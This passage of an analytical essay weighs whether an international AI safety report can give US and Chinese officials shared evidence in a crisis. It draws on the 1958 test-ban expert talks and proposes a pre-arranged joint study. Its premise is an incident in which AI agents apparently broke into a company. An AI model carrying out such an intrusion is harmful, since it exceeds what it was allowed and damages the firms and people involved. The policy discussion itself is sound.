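The opposite case would be harder. Suppose Alibaba's agents had broken into an American company, and three researchers from Beijing had spent six days at Alibaba's offices before declaring that it had withheld nothing important. Many American officials would have dismissed their findings, however good the work was.

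### Competing views of the Report's use in a crisis

Those who made the Report see it as a shared starting point for governments. Stephen Clare, one of its lead writers, has called it a shared evidence base. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, writes in his foreword to the 2026 edition that an up-to-date, shared understanding of AI's capabilities will "build trust". The best argument for this view is that officials in an emergency have no time to invent terms or commission a review of the research, and the Report already provides both.

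Some of the Report's evidence was out of date by July. Its statements about what agents could not do no longer held after the break-in, but its definitions of reward hacking and loss of control were as usable as before. Similarly, the negotiators after 1958 kept working with the experts' network of control posts long after the figures for its performance had changed. Officials could therefore take their vocabulary from the Report and their measurements from a newer source. They would need to agree on the Chinese and English terms beforehand, since "loss of control" and *anquan* would otherwise cause misunderstandings during a crisis.

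The argument that the Report lacks the standing for this role is mainly analysis, though it draws on facts that either government could cite. A shared finding is useful in a dispute because the other side cannot easily disown it. Washington declined to support the 2026 edition, Beijing has never cited it, and its authors are mostly Western. A Chinese delegate could respond to an American who quoted the Report by asking why the United States had stopped supporting it. Officials in Washington who oppose global governance could reject it without discussing its findings if a Chinese delegate quoted it.

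A defender could reply that supporting the Report never committed anyone to its content, so the missing name matters little. That is true legally but less so politically, because a government looks inconsistent when it attacks a text it has backed. A better reply is that official acceptance can get talks started but does not protect a finding for long, so the evidence still has to withstand challenge. Both leaders publicly accepted the conclusions of 1958, but by January 1959 the two sides were arguing about them.

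Bengio comes closest to the view that the Report can be useful without governments' signatures. Before the India summit he told Transformer that he did not expect treaties, but that "international coordination can be informal". The reception of the METR investigation supports him, since a Chinese ministry's newspaper used it within three days even though no government had commissioned or endorsed it. Chinese and American officials can likewise read the 2026 edition without telling anyone. If both sides of the incident channel had the same understanding of what an agent can do, a warning would need less explanation, even if neither side had ever cited the Report.

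If officials use the Report only quietly, neither side can hold the other to it. A Chinese official who privately accepts the Report's account of agents can drop it the following week, and the American side would have no text to cite. This may not matter much in the first few days of an emergency, when officials are trying to understand what happened. It would matter a great deal if they went on to negotiate, for example, a limit on testing dangerous agents, because they would have to define in writing which agents are dangerous.

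The last position is that only a joint study ordered by both governments would be enough. This too is analysis, based mostly on the record of 1958. Both governments would have asked for the findings, chosen the scientists and agreed on how to use the result, so each would find it hard to call the study foreign. They could also press their own companies for records, which Bengio cannot do. Bengio, speaking as a researcher and not as the Report's Chair, made the underlying argument to Transformer that an agreement is in countries' rational interest because "you want the other guy to follow some rules". Governments that want this need ways to check that the rules are followed, and the Report's 2026 edition shows that few exist.

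There are serious practical objections to a joint study. In 1958 the opening session came about three months after the first American proposal, and the report took another seven weeks, which is too slow for an emergency. The companies that hold the evidence might resist showing it to foreign scientists. A joint study could also make a shaky estimate look official, as happened with the experts' figures for underground tests.

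The two governments could meet the first objection by setting up the group before they need it and agreeing then on what its members may see after an incident. METR's list of the access investigators need would be a reasonable first draft of those terms. A company might accept a short visit by two scientists from each side, under rules it already knew, more readily than an open-ended demand during a crisis. The governments could address the worry about shaky estimates by deciding at the start how the group would revise its findings, which nobody did in 1958.

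A joint study would still have a use for the Report, because the scientists would need a summary of the research to start from. The 2026 edition is the obvious candidate, and they could use it without Washington rejoining or Beijing endorsing it. The group could first ask which limits on AI each country could check without seeing the other's secrets, a question that Bengio and colleagues leave open. Until someone answers it, a promise about dangerous models would depend on each government trusting the other's companies.
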